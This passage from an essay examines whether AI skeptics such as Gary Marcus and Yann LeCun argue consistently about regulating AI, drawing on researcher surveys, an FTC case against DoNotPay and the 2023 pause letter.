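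*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked researchers who work on language technology about AGI. Among those who thought AGI should be an important concern for their field, 74% thought recent research had brought it significantly closer, compared with 37% of the rest. Concern about AGI therefore tended to go with belief in progress. Yet 36% of respondents agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century, while only 17% thought that scaling existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% thought such a catastrophe was possible but did not agree with the claim about scaling. Women and members of underrepresented minorities were more likely to expect such a catastrophe. The paper suggests that one reason may be the disproportionate harm AI already does to these groups.

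A survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025) found that those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to expect more benefit than risk. Many people who are very confident in AI are optimistic and want less caution, so people who doubt AGI need not favor light regulation.

### Skeptics who oppose rules on models

LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that larger language models alone would not produce human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He uses this doubt to argue against regulating the technology. In 2024 he compared urgent work on controlling superintelligence to demanding rules in 1925 for transoceanic jets carrying hundreds of passengers, when nobody could have written good rules because engineers had not yet designed such aircraft.

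LeCun also wants governments to regulate applications instead of research and development. He thinks a company that sells a medical device should have to show that it works, but that the developer of a general model shouldn't be liable for everything other people do with it. He expects such liability to stop developers from releasing models openly, which would leave a few companies in control of AI. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that some leading companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety." He worked for Meta, which was then releasing its models openly and had an interest in this argument. But Marcus, who has no such interest, also fears regulatory capture.

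The aircraft comparison is a good argument against detailed technical standards for machines that don't exist, but a weaker one against duties to report accidents or let inspectors in, which don't require anyone to know the design. Research is also hard to separate from applications. In April 2023 AI Now, Gebru and others urged the EU to regulate general-purpose models throughout their development, because developers' choices about data and design affect every later product. A hospital that buys a model can't inspect or correct those choices. The Hugging Face attack also fits LeCun's distinction poorly, because it harmed an outside company before anyone had turned the model into an application.

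Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on how people use a model, not on the model itself. In a 2024 essay they described a model that writes a harmless-looking marketing email. If a criminal adds a link to malicious software, the email becomes an attack, but the model had no access to the link. An email scanner is better placed to catch it. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because those policies concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems. They support transparency and incident reporting, so they object to some kinds of strict rules, not to regulation in general.

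In *AI in the Crosshairs*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley*, the reviewer praises Marcus for saying that AI is usually harder than people think, but wishes he had been as humble about policy. The reviewer prefers enforceable guidelines written by industry associations to new national and global agencies. Marcus's answer in the book is that "the fox can't guard the henhouse." Regulators can be overconfident too, as the reviewer says, but an industry association has the same trouble predicting AI and more reason to be lenient.

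### Can a technology be both overrated and dangerous?

Critics sometimes accuse skeptics such as Marcus of inconsistency, because strict laws seem unnecessary if language models are as disappointing as the skeptics say. Whether the charge is fair depends on why the skeptic wants the laws.

A skeptic who fears unreliability can consistently support strict regulation, because part of the danger is that people overrate a system and therefore give it authority. This concern supports testing and certification for particular uses, liability for accidents, and laws against false advertising. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Unreliability is a poor reason to halt research, since research might make the systems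 more reliable.

Skeptics who warn about misuse are sometimes inconsistent. A fraudster can profit from a model that usually fails, so a skeptic can consistently worry about scams. Making a biological weapon is different, because it takes many steps and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model got each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and nobody corrected its errors, the attempt would succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A skeptic who says that models can't do such work at all can't also call them a serious biological threat, unless an expert is there to fix the errors. Hacking has been the clearest case since GPT-6 Astra, because the evidence of danger is also evidence that the technology isn't overrated, at least in this field.

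A company can amass power through its money, its data centers and the personal information it collects, even if its AI works poorly. But Marcus has also suggested that OpenAI could end up like WeWork, the office-rental company that collapsed after investors had valued it at $47 billion. A company about to fail is unlikely to rule the world. He can reconcile the two claims, but he needs to say whether he thinks OpenAI could do a lot of damage first or a different company will win.

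A skeptic can worry about future AI systems and still consider present ones overrated. But it is hard to choose what to regulate today, because strict rules for chatbots do little about an unreleased successor with a different design. Marcus's idea of a "dress rehearsal" partly addresses this problem, because an agency that learns to inspect language models will already have staff and legal powers when a different kind of system arrives.

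These grounds can support opposing laws. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep the most capable models from the public, but people who fear concentrated power have reason to want them released openly. Licensing might prevent accidents, but it favors companies that can afford lawyers. Concern about future systems justifies inspecting private research, which a law limited to hospitals and power grids would not cover. A skeptic who has all four concerns, as Marcus roughly does, must decide which danger matters most when the laws conflict.

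His signature on the 2023 letter is the hardest part of his record to defend. The letter called for a pause in training larger models, though he didn't believe such models would lead to AGI, and the pause would have left GPT-4 in use with all its faults. His best defense is that a pause would have given governments time to act before companies gave more powerful models to more people. The letter also called for auditing, liability for harm, new regulators and public funding for safety research, and he himself called for all four over the next 18 months.
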